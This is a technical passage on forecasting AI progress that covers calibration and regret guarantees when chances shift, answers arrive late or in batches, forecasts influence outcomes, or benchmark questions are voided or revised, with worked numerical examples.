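The forecaster can then use a very crude method. She states the frequency of events so far, shrunk towards 50% as in calibeating, and throws away her record every $b$ questions. Each fresh start costs her at most $\tfrac14(1+\ln b)$ compared with the best constant forecast for those $b$ questions. That constant is itself worse than the true chance, but only by the squared distance between them, which adds up to at most $bV$ over the whole period. Her expected regret is therefore at most

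$$\frac{T}{b}\cdot\frac{1+\ln b}{4} + bV.$$

With $b$ near $\sqrt{T/V}$, this is of order $\sqrt{TV}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The average per question goes to zero if $V$ grows more slowly than $T$.

Suppose the chance of a "yes" rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 400 questions, so that $V$ is 0.6. If the forecaster keeps her whole record, she can guarantee an expected regret of at most 13.6 against someone who knows every chance exactly. If she starts again every 100 questions, the guarantee improves to 5.9, or 0.015 per question. Restarting helps here because old results are misleading when the chance keeps moving. These figures use the actual distances, which are smaller than the general formula allows.

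### Calibration when the chances change

The worst-case calibration rate of about $T^{2/3}$ allows for an adversary who changes the outcome probabilities in every round. AI progress is probably less adversarial. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) shows that a forecaster can achieve a smaller error when the probabilities change less, without knowing in advance how much they will change.

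They measure change in two ways. $C$ is the total distance of the chances from a typical chance, namely their median:

$$C = \min_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|q_t - p|.$$

$W$ is the number of stable periods, which is one more than the number of times the chance changes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the calibration error is then of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{WT}\right\}.$$

In a sequence of 400 questions, the chance of "yes" might be 20% for the first half and 80% for the second. Any number from 20% to 80% is then a median, and $C$ is $200 \times 0.6 = 120$. $W$ is 2 because there are two stable periods. The first expression is 56 and the second is 28, so the guarantee is the smaller value, 28. The worst-case rate gives 54. The table compares this example with other patterns, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

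| Chance of "yes" over 400 questions | $C$ | $W$ | $\sqrt{T}+(TC)^{1/3}$ | $\sqrt{WT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% throughout | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% for 200 questions, then 80% | 120 | 2 | 56 | 28 |
| 30%, except for 10 questions in the middle at 90% | 6 | 3 | 33 | 35 |
| Rises in equal steps from 20% to 80% | 60 | 400 | 49 | 400 |

The improvement is large for a single clean break but only from 54 to 49 for a steady climb, which may be the more realistic pattern when models improve every few weeks.

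The $\sqrt{WT}$ part comes from adding up the error from each stable period. In a stable period of $n$ questions, a forecaster can keep her error to about $\sqrt n$ by learning a single probability. Two periods of 200 questions contribute about 14 each, for a total of about 28.

The part with $C$ comes from looking at how often the forecaster uses each value on the grid of possible forecasts. In the worst case in Hart's proof, she uses every value equally often. Liu and colleagues prove that, with one particular method, she rarely states values far from the typical chance unless the chances themselves move far from it. When she regularly uses fewer values, less bad luck accumulates, so she can use a finer grid. For 400 questions, the grid would have about 20 values if the chance never changed, 11 if $C$ were 120, and 7 in the worst case.

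The forecaster knows neither $C$ nor $W$ in advance. She starts by assuming little change and calculates her calibration error after every outcome. If the error grows larger than that assumption allows, she doubles her estimate of $C$. She also tests whether past outcomes are consistent with a stable probability, and each failed test indicates a break.

Working independently, Huang and colleagues obtained a bound of order $\min\{T^{2/3}, \sqrt{WT}\}$. The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper had only the part of the bound that depends on $C$. After the two teams learned of each other's work, they realised that either approach could give both guarantees. Huang and colleagues also extend theirs to multicalibration, a stricter standard that applies to each group of questions separately.

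For records as short as those in AI forecasting, these results are mainly of theoretical interest. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the logarithmic factors in Liu and colleagues' theorem multiply the $\sqrt T$ term by about 7 at 400 questions, raising it from 20 to 147 before any constant is applied. Hart's bound has no such factor and a constant of about 1, so his figure of 54 is still the better guarantee at that length. The new method may well do much better in practice than its proof guarantees, but Liu and colleagues' main results are theorems, not tests on forecasting records.

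The total error can also be small even when the error in one year is large, as happened with the forecaster who said 35% throughout. To guarantee calibration within each year, she could restart a calibrated method every January. But with 50 questions a year, the $T^{2/3}$ rate allows an average error of 0.27.

### Before a break shows in the outcomes

Every method described so far detects a break from outcomes, so none can predict one. For example, two worlds could have the same record up to today, with the chance of a "yes" staying at 20% in one and jumping to 80% tomorrow in the other. A method that uses only the record must make the same forecast in both. If it forecasts 50%, its expected Brier score on tomorrow's question is 0.09 worse in either world than the score of a forecaster who knows the true chance. Any other forecast would have a larger gap in one of the two worlds.

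Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the slower and faster trends. This was a reasonable hedge of this kind, but the forecasts proved too low. He had corrected them by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Epoch AI later dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, well before Todd could be confident of it.

Earlier warning has to come from evidence other than resolved questions. From August to October 2026, METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's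 own research. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A forecaster can turn such a report into a source that assumes faster progress and add it to her pool. The regret bound limits how much she loses if the report is wrong. But until some questions resolve, she must judge METR's evidence herself to decide how much weight to give the source.

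## What happens when answers come years later or many at once?

The guarantees described so far assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before she makes her next forecast. Questions about AI often break this assumption. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is asked what the best benchmark scores will be in 2025, 2027 and 2030, and how much of America's electricity AI will use by 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The panel forecasts every month, so if it continues, it will have forecast around 180 times before anyone can score its first answers about 2040. Other questions resolve quickly but all on the same day, such as those in the yearly surveys about where AI will stand on 31 December.

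Late answers weaken a guarantee roughly in proportion to the number of questions still unanswered. If the delays keep growing, the guarantee can disappear.

### Why the proof needs each answer in time

The proof that Bayesian weighting keeps the forecaster's regret below $\ln N$ relies on terms that cancel from one round to the next. They cancel only if her weights already reflect every earlier outcome.

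Suppose one source gives each of two events an 80% chance, another gives each a 20% chance, and both events happen. The table shows the forecaster's probabilities when she learns the first outcome before making her second forecast, and when she learns it afterwards.

| First answer arrives | First forecast | Second forecast | Product | Regret against the 80% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second forecast | 50% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
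| After the second forecast | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The late answer pushes her regret above $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the bound for two sources. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a more elaborate weighting method. By the time a result arrives, other results may have changed the weights that produced its forecast, and applying the late result to the current weights breaks the cancellation.

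### One copy for each waiting question

Suppose every answer arrives $d$ rounds late, so the forecaster makes $d$ more forecasts before seeing it. Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich found the best worst-case method for this problem in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002). The forecaster runs $d+1$ separate copies of the ordinary algorithm in rotation. With a delay of two rounds, the first copy handles questions 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second handles 2, 5, 8, and the third handles 3, 6, 9. Each copy receives the answer to its last question before it makes its next forecast, so the usual proof applies to it.

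Each copy's regret is at most $\ln N$ under the log loss, so the total is at most $(d+1)\ln N$. With ten sources, monthly questions and a two-year delay, there are 25 copies, and the bound rises from 2.3 to about 58. The forecaster then needs 84 questions, or seven years of questions, before the bound improves on the guarantee for always saying 50%, compared with four questions if there were no delay. If every answer took 15 years, she would need 50 years of questions.

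A better algorithm could not avoid this. Suppose the outcome and the sources' forecasts change only once every 25 rounds. The forecaster has to make all 25 forecasts in a block before she sees the first answer from it, so each block is like a single round whose loss counts 25 times.

Delays in AI forecasting are rarely constant. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend the method by creating copies as needed. When a question opens, the forecaster picks any copy that isn't waiting for an answer, and starts a new one if all of them are. The number of copies is therefore one more than $G$, the largest number of earlier questions that are ever waiting when she makes a forecast. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most $f(T)$ after $T$ questions, and the delays don't depend on her forecasts, her regret is at most

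$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{G+1}\right).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives her average regret, which has the same bound after $T$ questions as the ordinary algorithm's after $T/(G+1)$. If 24 questions are always waiting, her bound after 1,000 questions is the same as the ordinary algorithm's after only 40. The calibration bound weakens in the same way, because the calibration error of the whole record is at most the sum of the copies' errors. With 24 questions waiting, Hart's bound on the average calibration error after 1,000 questions rises from 0.09 to 0.28.

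This formula depends on how many questions are unresolved at once, regardless of how long they take to resolve. Adding a single question about 2040 to hundreds of quick ones requires at most one extra copy.

The method's practical drawbacks, as Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019) point out in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, are that each copy sees only part of the data and that the copies never share what they learn. Over 20 years of monthly questions, each of the 25 copies would handle only nine or ten. Korotin and colleagues instead use one set of weights, which they update more cautiously as answers arrive. Their bound depends on the total delay $D$, the sum over all questions of the number of rounds each answer is late. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi with the first bound of this type, of order $\sqrt{(T+D)\ln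 N}$, for delays that vary from round to round.

Such bounds are attractive when long delays are rare, but weaker for the Brier score when delays are long throughout. For ten sources and those 240 monthly questions, the regret bound of Korotin and colleagues is about 113 even with the best learning rate, while always forecasting 50% gives a total Brier score of 60. Separate copies of the aggregating algorithm guarantee regret of at most 29.

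Delay does much less harm if the outcomes are independent and their probabilities never change. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Because an old answer is as informative as a new one, the forecaster incurs extra regret only for the period before answers start to arrive. Forecasters of AI progress can't assume these conditions hold, since a two-year-old answer may reflect a slower trend.

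### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration (calibration within each group of questions) can also be guaranteed when answers arrive late. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) splits the forecaster's work between two parts.

The first part looks for a weakness in the record. It chooses a test $h_t$, which multiplies the error $y-p$ by a weight depending on the forecast and on facts about the question. A positive weight on mathematics questions, for example, tests whether the forecasts in that group have been too low. The second part chooses the next forecast, at random if necessary, so that the chosen test is expected to find an error of no more than a tiny amount $\varepsilon_t$, whichever outcome occurs. In expectation, the error on any test $h$ in the permitted set then satisfies

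$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(p_t)(y_t-p_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t) + \text{regret} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t + \text{regret},$$

where the regret is that of the first part, compared with always choosing the best single test.

Only the first part learns from outcomes, so Farina and Perdomo replace it with a method that works with delayed outcomes and keep the second part unchanged. If the tests are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, Quanrud and Khashabi's method gives a multicalibration error of order $\sqrt{T+D}$, where $T$ is the number of questions and $D$ is the total delay. The average error per question then goes to zero if $D$ grows more slowly than $T^2$.

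A constant delay of 24 rounds easily meets this condition and makes the bound about five times as large. A tournament that reveals all its answers at the end fails the condition because its first answer is $T-1$ rounds late, its second $T-2$, and so on, for a total delay of about $T^2/2$.

### A coin that waits longer each time

Delays that grow in this way can make low regret impossible, even for a forecaster who states the exact chance every time. Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor came across the problem while studying how to predict the results of computations too large to run. Small computations finish early and large ones finish late, so the delays keep growing for a program that learns from the small ones.

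*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives an example with a series of fair coins. Before seeing how each coin lands, a forecaster gives a probability of heads once for the first coin, ten times for the second, a hundred times for the third, and so on. Nothing she knows helps to predict the current coin, so the right forecast is always 50%. Her rivals are two gamblers, one who always says 100% and one who always says 0%. The table shows total Brier scores if the coins land tails, heads, tails, heads.

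| Coin | Times forecast | Result | Always 50% | Always 100% | Always 0% | Average regret of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | heads | 2.75 | 1 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 101 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 101 | 1,010 | 0.16 |

After the third coin, the correct forecaster is 73 points ahead of the gambler who always says 100%, but after the fourth she is 177 points behind. Each new coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the forecasts so far, so a gambler who gets it right makes up for every earlier mistake. A method that weights sources by their total scores would keep switching to whichever gambler had most recently been lucky.

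No other forecaster could do better. She has to make all her forecasts of a coin before she sees it, and any forecast of a fair coin has an expected Brier score of at least 0.25. After each coin, one of the gamblers has been right about it, and so has lost at most about 0.1 per forecast overall. Her expected average regret after each coin is therefore at least 0.15, however many coins she sees. The bounds based on total delay still hold, but the delays here add up to about $0.41T^2$ by the end of each coin, which is just too fast for those bounds to help.

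Giving later forecasts less weight would fix this example, since each coin could then count about equally. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that the gamblers would do well again if the number of forecasts grew even faster. Adjusting the weights for each new pattern of delays would amount to specifying in advance which source the algorithm should trust.

The EvOp algorithm deals with delayed answers by ignoring most of the record. To compare two sources, it finds a question on which they disagree, waits for the answer, and only then picks the next question for that comparison. A coin toss that the sources forecast many times therefore counts only once. EvOp then follows the source that does best in its least favourable comparison, with small adjustments that keep the number of comparisons manageable. If one of the sources gives the true probabilities, EvOp's forecasts eventually converge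 to that source's forecasts.

Convergence can take a very long time. After 111,111 forecasts, the algorithm has only six results to work with, and each further result takes ten times as many forecasts. Twenty results would take about $10^{19}$ forecasts. In general, the bound on the time to convergence comes from applying the delay repeatedly, with more repetitions for a smaller chance of error. Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling their bounds weak is an understatement.

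EvOp also isn't guaranteed to find the best source if none is exactly right. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasting, where every source is likely to be somewhat wrong.

### Forty questions with one cause

A new training method may raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who answers forty questions about those benchmarks is partly forecasting forty times whether the method will work, much like forecasting the coin a thousand times. If all forty questions close on the same day, the forecaster has only one chance to learn from the results.

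Forecasters already answer questions in batches. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence scores predictions its author registered on 13 December 2024 in AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next survey a year later. Someone who took part in both could use the first survey's results when answering the second, but could not use one benchmark result to correct another forecast within the same year.

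Suppose one source expects the training method to work and says 90% on all forty questions, while another says 10%. A forecaster who trusts them equally says 50% on each. If the method works and breaks all forty records, her log loss is 27.7, the first source's is 4.2, and her regret is 23.5. If the answers had arrived one at a time, Bayesian weighting would have kept her regret below 0.7, because she would have learned from the first few results which source to believe.

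Adamskiy, Bellotti and colleagues (2017) prove in *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* that losses on this scale are unavoidable. For batches of $K$ questions with forecasts from $N$ sources, their method has regret of at most $K \ln N$ under log loss. They also show that, in a general setting that includes log loss, an adversary can force regret that large with the first batch. With two sources and yes-or-no questions, the adversary can do this by having one source forecast 100% on every question and the other 0%.

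Their method uses one set of weights and updates them more slowly. After each batch, it multiplies a source's weight by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the source gave to the outcomes, instead of by their product. In the example, the optimistic source ends the year with nine times the weight of the other, as if only one question had resolved. With ordinary updating, it would have $9^{40}$ times the weight of the other, and the forecaster would say 90% on the next forty questions instead of 82%. If progress stalled and none of the next forty records was broken, her total loss would be 92 instead of 69.

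Adamskiy and colleagues tested the method on house sales in Ames, Iowa. The records gave only the month of each sale, so each month formed a batch. The method was about as accurate as separate copies were on average over 500 random orderings of the sales. The copies' results depended on which copy received which house.

The original bound of $\ln N$ holds again if each batch counts as a single round, with a loss equal to the average over its questions. With ten sources and one batch a year, it takes four years for the guarantee to improve on always saying 50%. This scoring is reasonable for forecasts that share a cause, but it treats a survey of forty questions as no more informative than a survey of one.

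A shared cause and late answers together weaken a regret bound. Adversarial bounds do not require independent outcomes, so they hold for forty benchmarks that rise together, provided that the answers arrive one by one. Late answers do less harm when the outcomes have separate causes. If forty fair coins had decided the questions in the example, the forecaster who said 50% would have beaten the better of the two sources by about 15 points on average, without seeing any answers.

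Error bars for a forecaster's track record have to allow for shared causes, even though regret bounds do not. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of working, and all forty records will fall if it does and none if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 10% on every question is exactly right, yet there is a 10% chance that all forty events happen. If we tested her calibration as though the questions were independent, we would calculate that chance as $10^{-40}$ and wrongly conclude that she was badly calibrated. This error comes from assuming independence, and would remain however she had combined her sources.

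### Learning from early signs

A forecaster who can't wait until 2040 may look for a proxy that resolves sooner. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, study this approach for an online bookshop that wants to predict whether a customer will finish an ebook within 90 days. How far the customer has read after one day is a useful proxy. The bookshop can quickly learn how far readers get in each new book in the first day, and separately learn how often people who get that far go on to finish.

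The second step still has to wait 90 days for answers, but it can combine the answers for all books. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of values the proxy can take, the regret then grows with the sum of the delay and the number of books instead of their product. For 20 kinds of AI question and a delay of 24 rounds, the sum is 44 and the product is 480.

Unlike the other guarantees in this section, this improvement requires that the outcome depend on the book only through the proxy and that the chance of finishing from a given page stay the same. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, study the role of such a stable link for a learner who chooses among $K$ options, sees an early signal at once, and learns the loss from her choice $d$ rounds later. If an adversary can change the link between signal and loss, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$,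 apart from logarithmic factors, which is no better than without the signal. If the link is stable and the signal has $S$ possible values, the smaller of $S$ and $d$ replaces $d$ in this formula. With ten options, a delay of 24 and four signal values, this lowers the rate by about a third. In both cases, the link between choices and signals can change freely.

For AI, a forecaster might use benchmark scores in 2027 as a proxy for what AI will do in the economy by 2030. This method can tolerate a change in the pace of benchmark progress, but it requires the relationship between scores and economic effects to stay the same. That relationship is hard to rely on, because developers may train models for a particular test, which raises the score without an equal gain in usefulness. For events that happen only once, such as the first AI solution to a Millennium problem, the forecaster has no earlier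 cases from which to learn the relationship.

Relying on a poor proxy can be worse than using none. In a simulation by Mann and colleagues, a forecaster who relied on a proxy that was pure noise did much worse in most cases than one who ignored it. Relying on the proxy could still do better than ignoring it when it was informative three quarters of the time. The researchers therefore added a correction that lets the forecast depend on the item as well as the proxy. This version did best in their tests on real data, which included predicting activity on GitHub.

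A forecaster can also use short-term questions to estimate how reliable each source is. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel about METR's time horizons at the end of the year and about AI's effect on society by 2040, so a forecaster could give more weight in the long-term forecasts to panellists who do well on the short-term questions. A regret bound for the short-term questions would still hold, but it would not extend to the long-term ones, because the people who best predict next year's benchmarks may be poor at predicting AI's long-term effect on society.

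Forecasting errors on one question don't always carry over to another. In one small example, the post on Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores for 2025 and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. If the benchmark results had arrived first, treating them as a sign of general overoptimism would have lowered a revenue forecast that was already far too low.

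The forecaster can hedge by treating the proxy-based forecast and one that ignores proxies as separate sources, but only the long-term outcomes can show which is better. With monthly questions and a two-year delay, the guarantee limits the extra loss from choosing between them, compared with using the better source throughout, to $25 \ln 2$, or about 17. This guarantee improves on always saying 50% only after 25 questions.

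## Do the guarantees hold when forecasts influence outcomes or questions are dropped?

A forecast about 2040 may be public for 15 years before anyone can score it. In that time it could change what investors, AI companies or regulators do, and so change the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative. The question may also lapse, for instance if developers stop using the benchmark it refers to.

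Some calibration guarantees hold even when forecasts influence outcomes, but the resulting forecasts can be calibrated and still useless. When some questions are dropped, the guarantees cover only the questions that resolve. The resolved questions are a fair sample only if the others were dropped for reasons unrelated to their answers.

### Evidence that AI forecasts change events

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent to AI and make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may slow development. The review gives little evidence of this from AI. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry turned this into a shared roadmap, and Gordon Moore said that companies kept pace with it because they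 expected to fall behind otherwise.

The clearest documented case of influence in AI concerns share prices. On 22 February 2026, the analysis firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI agents cause mass layoffs and a financial crisis. The Dow Jones index fell 1.7% the next day, although *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (Semafor, 2026) notes that uncertainty about tariffs also contributed. *Will AI Doom Us All?* (McLean, 2026) points out that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone fell much further and seemed to have little in common except that the memo named them, which is better evidence of influence than the fall in the index.

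The memo was presented as a scenario, not a prediction. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* reports that Alap Shah, who co-wrote the memo, wanted it to help prevent the events it described.

There is much less evidence that forecasts affect AI capabilities. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, notes that Vice President Vance had mentioned the *AI 2027* scenario and that a White House adviser reacted when one of its creators moved its dates later. This shows that policymakers were paying attention, but not that any laboratory worked faster or slower. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. If so, a forecast might appear to have caused investment that actually prompted the forecast.

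### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the theoretical debate to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that an election poll forecast can account for its own effect and still be correct, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved the same for markets.

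Let $R(P)$ be the chance of an event if the forecaster publishes the probability $P$. Her forecast is correct if $R(P) = P$. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so $R(P) - P$ is at least zero when $P$ is 0 and at most zero when $P$ is 1. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere in between, and that value of $P$ is a correct forecast. (The original papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several related forecasts at once.)

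Suppose a high forecast for a dangerous AI capability leads regulators to slow the work, so that the chance of the capability appearing within a year is 80% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80% then makes the chance 40%, and a forecast of 40% makes it 60%. Only a forecast of about 53% matches the chance that results from it.

To find that number, she has to know how people will react. If the regulators reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 64%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that knowing their reaction includes knowing how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

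The proof also fails if people act only when a forecast crosses a threshold, because $R$ then jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% is then followed by few cases, and any other forecast by many, so no forecast is correct. The government behaves almost exactly like the adversary from the earlier sections, who makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50%.

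### Staying calibrated whatever the reaction

A forecaster in this position can still be calibrated over many questions. Perdomo argues that some methods stay calibrated even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This adversary could produce any outcome that people reacting to a forecast could, so the guarantee covers their reactions too. The forecaster doesn't need to know $R$, and the guarantee holds even if $R$ jumps at thresholds or changes from one question to the next.

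Most earlier convergence proofs for performative forecasts required outcomes to respond gradually to the forecast. Perdomo notes that this excluded common cases such as school counsellors who give extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. Funding decisions and regulatory triggers often depend on similar thresholds.

His main example of a suitable method is defensive forecasting. It allows outcomes to react to the forecast however abruptly, but the tests of calibration must still change gradually as the forecast changes.

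Perdomo also shows how to turn such a method into a single rule for future questions. After $n$ questions, the forecaster has used $n$ slightly different rules, one per question. For each new question, she picks one of them at random. If new questions resemble the old ones and people react to forecasts as before, then with probability $1-\delta$ her average error on each of $K$ tests is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

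For ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound on the average error is 0.12 after 10,000 questions. After 38 questions it is 2.0, which guarantees nothing because the average error cannot exceed 1.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all these tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In a version of his example, funders support AI projects roughly in line with a forecaster's probability that each will succeed. A project's chance of success is ten percentage points above her forecast if she says 50% or less, and ten points below it if she says more (Perdomo uses a gap of one point). The table shows 200 projects, assuming that success rates match these chances exactly.

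| Forecasts | Successes forecast | Actual successes | Total Brier score | Smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% in turn | 101 | 101 | 50.2 | 0.1 |
| Always 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always 100% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 |

The forecaster who alternates between 50% and 51% has almost no smooth calibration error, because the ten extra successes at 50% offset the shortfall of ten at 51%. But her forecasts do not distinguish the projects that succeed from those that fail. On the same 200 outcomes, a constant forecast of 50.5% would have scored slightly better.

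Defensive forecasting leads to the same place. Suppose a critic multiplies each error by $\tfrac12 - p_t$, a weight that changes gradually with the forecast. Forecasts below 50% are too low and get a positive weight, while those above 50% are too high and get a negative one, so every round adds to the total on average. The expected total is

$$0.1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|p_t - \tfrac12\right|.$$

Defensive forecasting keeps this total below about $1.63\sqrt T$, so the forecasts' average distance from 50% must shrink to zero as $T$ grows, even though forecasts near 50% are among the least accurate she could publish.

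Always forecasting 0% deprives most projects of funding, so nine in ten fail, whereas nine in ten succeed if the forecast is always 100%. Anyone who wants the projects to succeed would strongly prefer the second outcome, but both forecasts get the same Brier score. Both also score far better than well-calibrated forecasts near 50%, which gives the forecaster a reason to choose either extreme.

### Regret against rivals who would have changed the outcomes

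Ordinary regret does not reveal the problem, because it scores every rival on the outcomes that followed the published forecasts. With 101 successes, a rival who always said 0% has a Brier total of 101. The forecaster's total is 50.2, so her regret against him is minus 50.8, and she appears to have done far better. But if he had published his forecasts instead, there would have been only 20 successes and his total would have been 20, which is 30.2 better than hers.

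A forecaster is performatively stable if no rival in a given set beats her on the outcomes that her own forecasts produced. She is performatively optimal if no rival would have scored better had his forecasts been published instead of hers. Perdomo proves that calibration on suitable tests guarantees stability under the Brier score, but his example shows that it does not guarantee optimality. Checking whether she is optimal requires experiments or a reliable model of how people react to forecasts, because the record contains no outcomes that followed the rivals' forecasts.

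The next table applies this reasoning to the guarantees from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | If outcomes can react to the published number |
|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error and calibration distance, of order $\sqrt T$ | Holds |
| Ordinary calibration error, of order $T^{2/3}$ | Fails |
| U-calibration, for people who act on thresholds | Fails |
| Regret of the aggregating algorithm and fixed share | Holds, but only on the outcomes that followed the combined forecasts |
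| Calibeating with observed frequencies | Holds, but only on the outcomes that followed the corrected forecasts |
| Coverage of ranges that widen after a miss | Holds |

The methods whose guarantees hold when forecasts influence outcomes are deterministic, so an adversary can already work out the next forecast and gains nothing by seeing it. The other methods rely on a random draw, and their guarantees fail if the outcome depends on the number drawn.

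Benchmark questions often call for a whole distribution of possible scores. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends defensive forecasting to such distributions and keeps the $\sqrt T$ rate for any sequence of outcomes. However, the forecaster randomises, and the bound averages over its random draws while holding the outcomes fixed, so the bound does not cover outcomes that react to the draw.

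### Forecasts that depend on the response

Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In their Covid example, a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Someone forecasting AI could likewise give one probability that a capability will appear by 2028 if a new regulation passes, and another if it does not.

Conditioning a forecast on the stated response removes the forecast's influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. For example, if regulators have private evidence that a capability is close, their decision to act is a sign that it may soon appear. A forecast conditional on the regulation passing would then reflect that evidence as well as the regulation's effect.

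Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to mislead. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success with funding and none without it. If the forecaster reports this truthfully and the funders go ahead, her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 0% in both cases, the funders decline, the project fails and she scores a perfect 0. Nobody checks her false forecast for the funded case, because the project was never funded. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally cannot ensure correct forecasts in such settings.

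One proposed remedy is to score an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. For example, if two independent outcomes follow the same forecast $p$ and each has true chance $q$, the product $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ averages $(p-q)^2$. But a first AI solution to a famous problem happens only once, so there is no second outcome to use.

### Voided questions and changing benchmarks

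A conditional forecast has no outcome if its condition never arises. Ordinary questions about AI can lose their outcomes too, or get different ones from those the forecasters had in mind. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had several such problems:

- **Persuasion.** Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, which voided the question.
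- **RE-Bench.** The result covered five of the seven tasks. By Epoch AI's estimate, the highest possible average over all seven is 1.82. For five tasks, the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.
- **OSWorld.** After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the best score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The test itself had also changed, because an update in July replaced or altered most of its tasks.
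- **FrontierMath.** The survey's updated starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only about 18.7%.

If a question had asked whether the best OSWorld score would pass 70%, the revision would have changed the answer from no to yes. The Brier score of a forecaster who had given this a 30% chance would have risen from 0.09 to 0.49. One reversed answer can change a forecaster's regret against a source by up to 2, which is more than the aggregating algorithm's entire bound of 1.15 for ten sources.

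SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can lose its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently, out of 500 in the benchmark. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the reviewed problems (about 82). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%.

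Flaws in the tests may partly explain why the best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, below the median forecast of 88%. Respondents could have been right about the models' programming ability and wrong about the score. But the flaws do not strictly limit scores, because models can sometimes pass a flawed test from memory. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so its training data must have included them.

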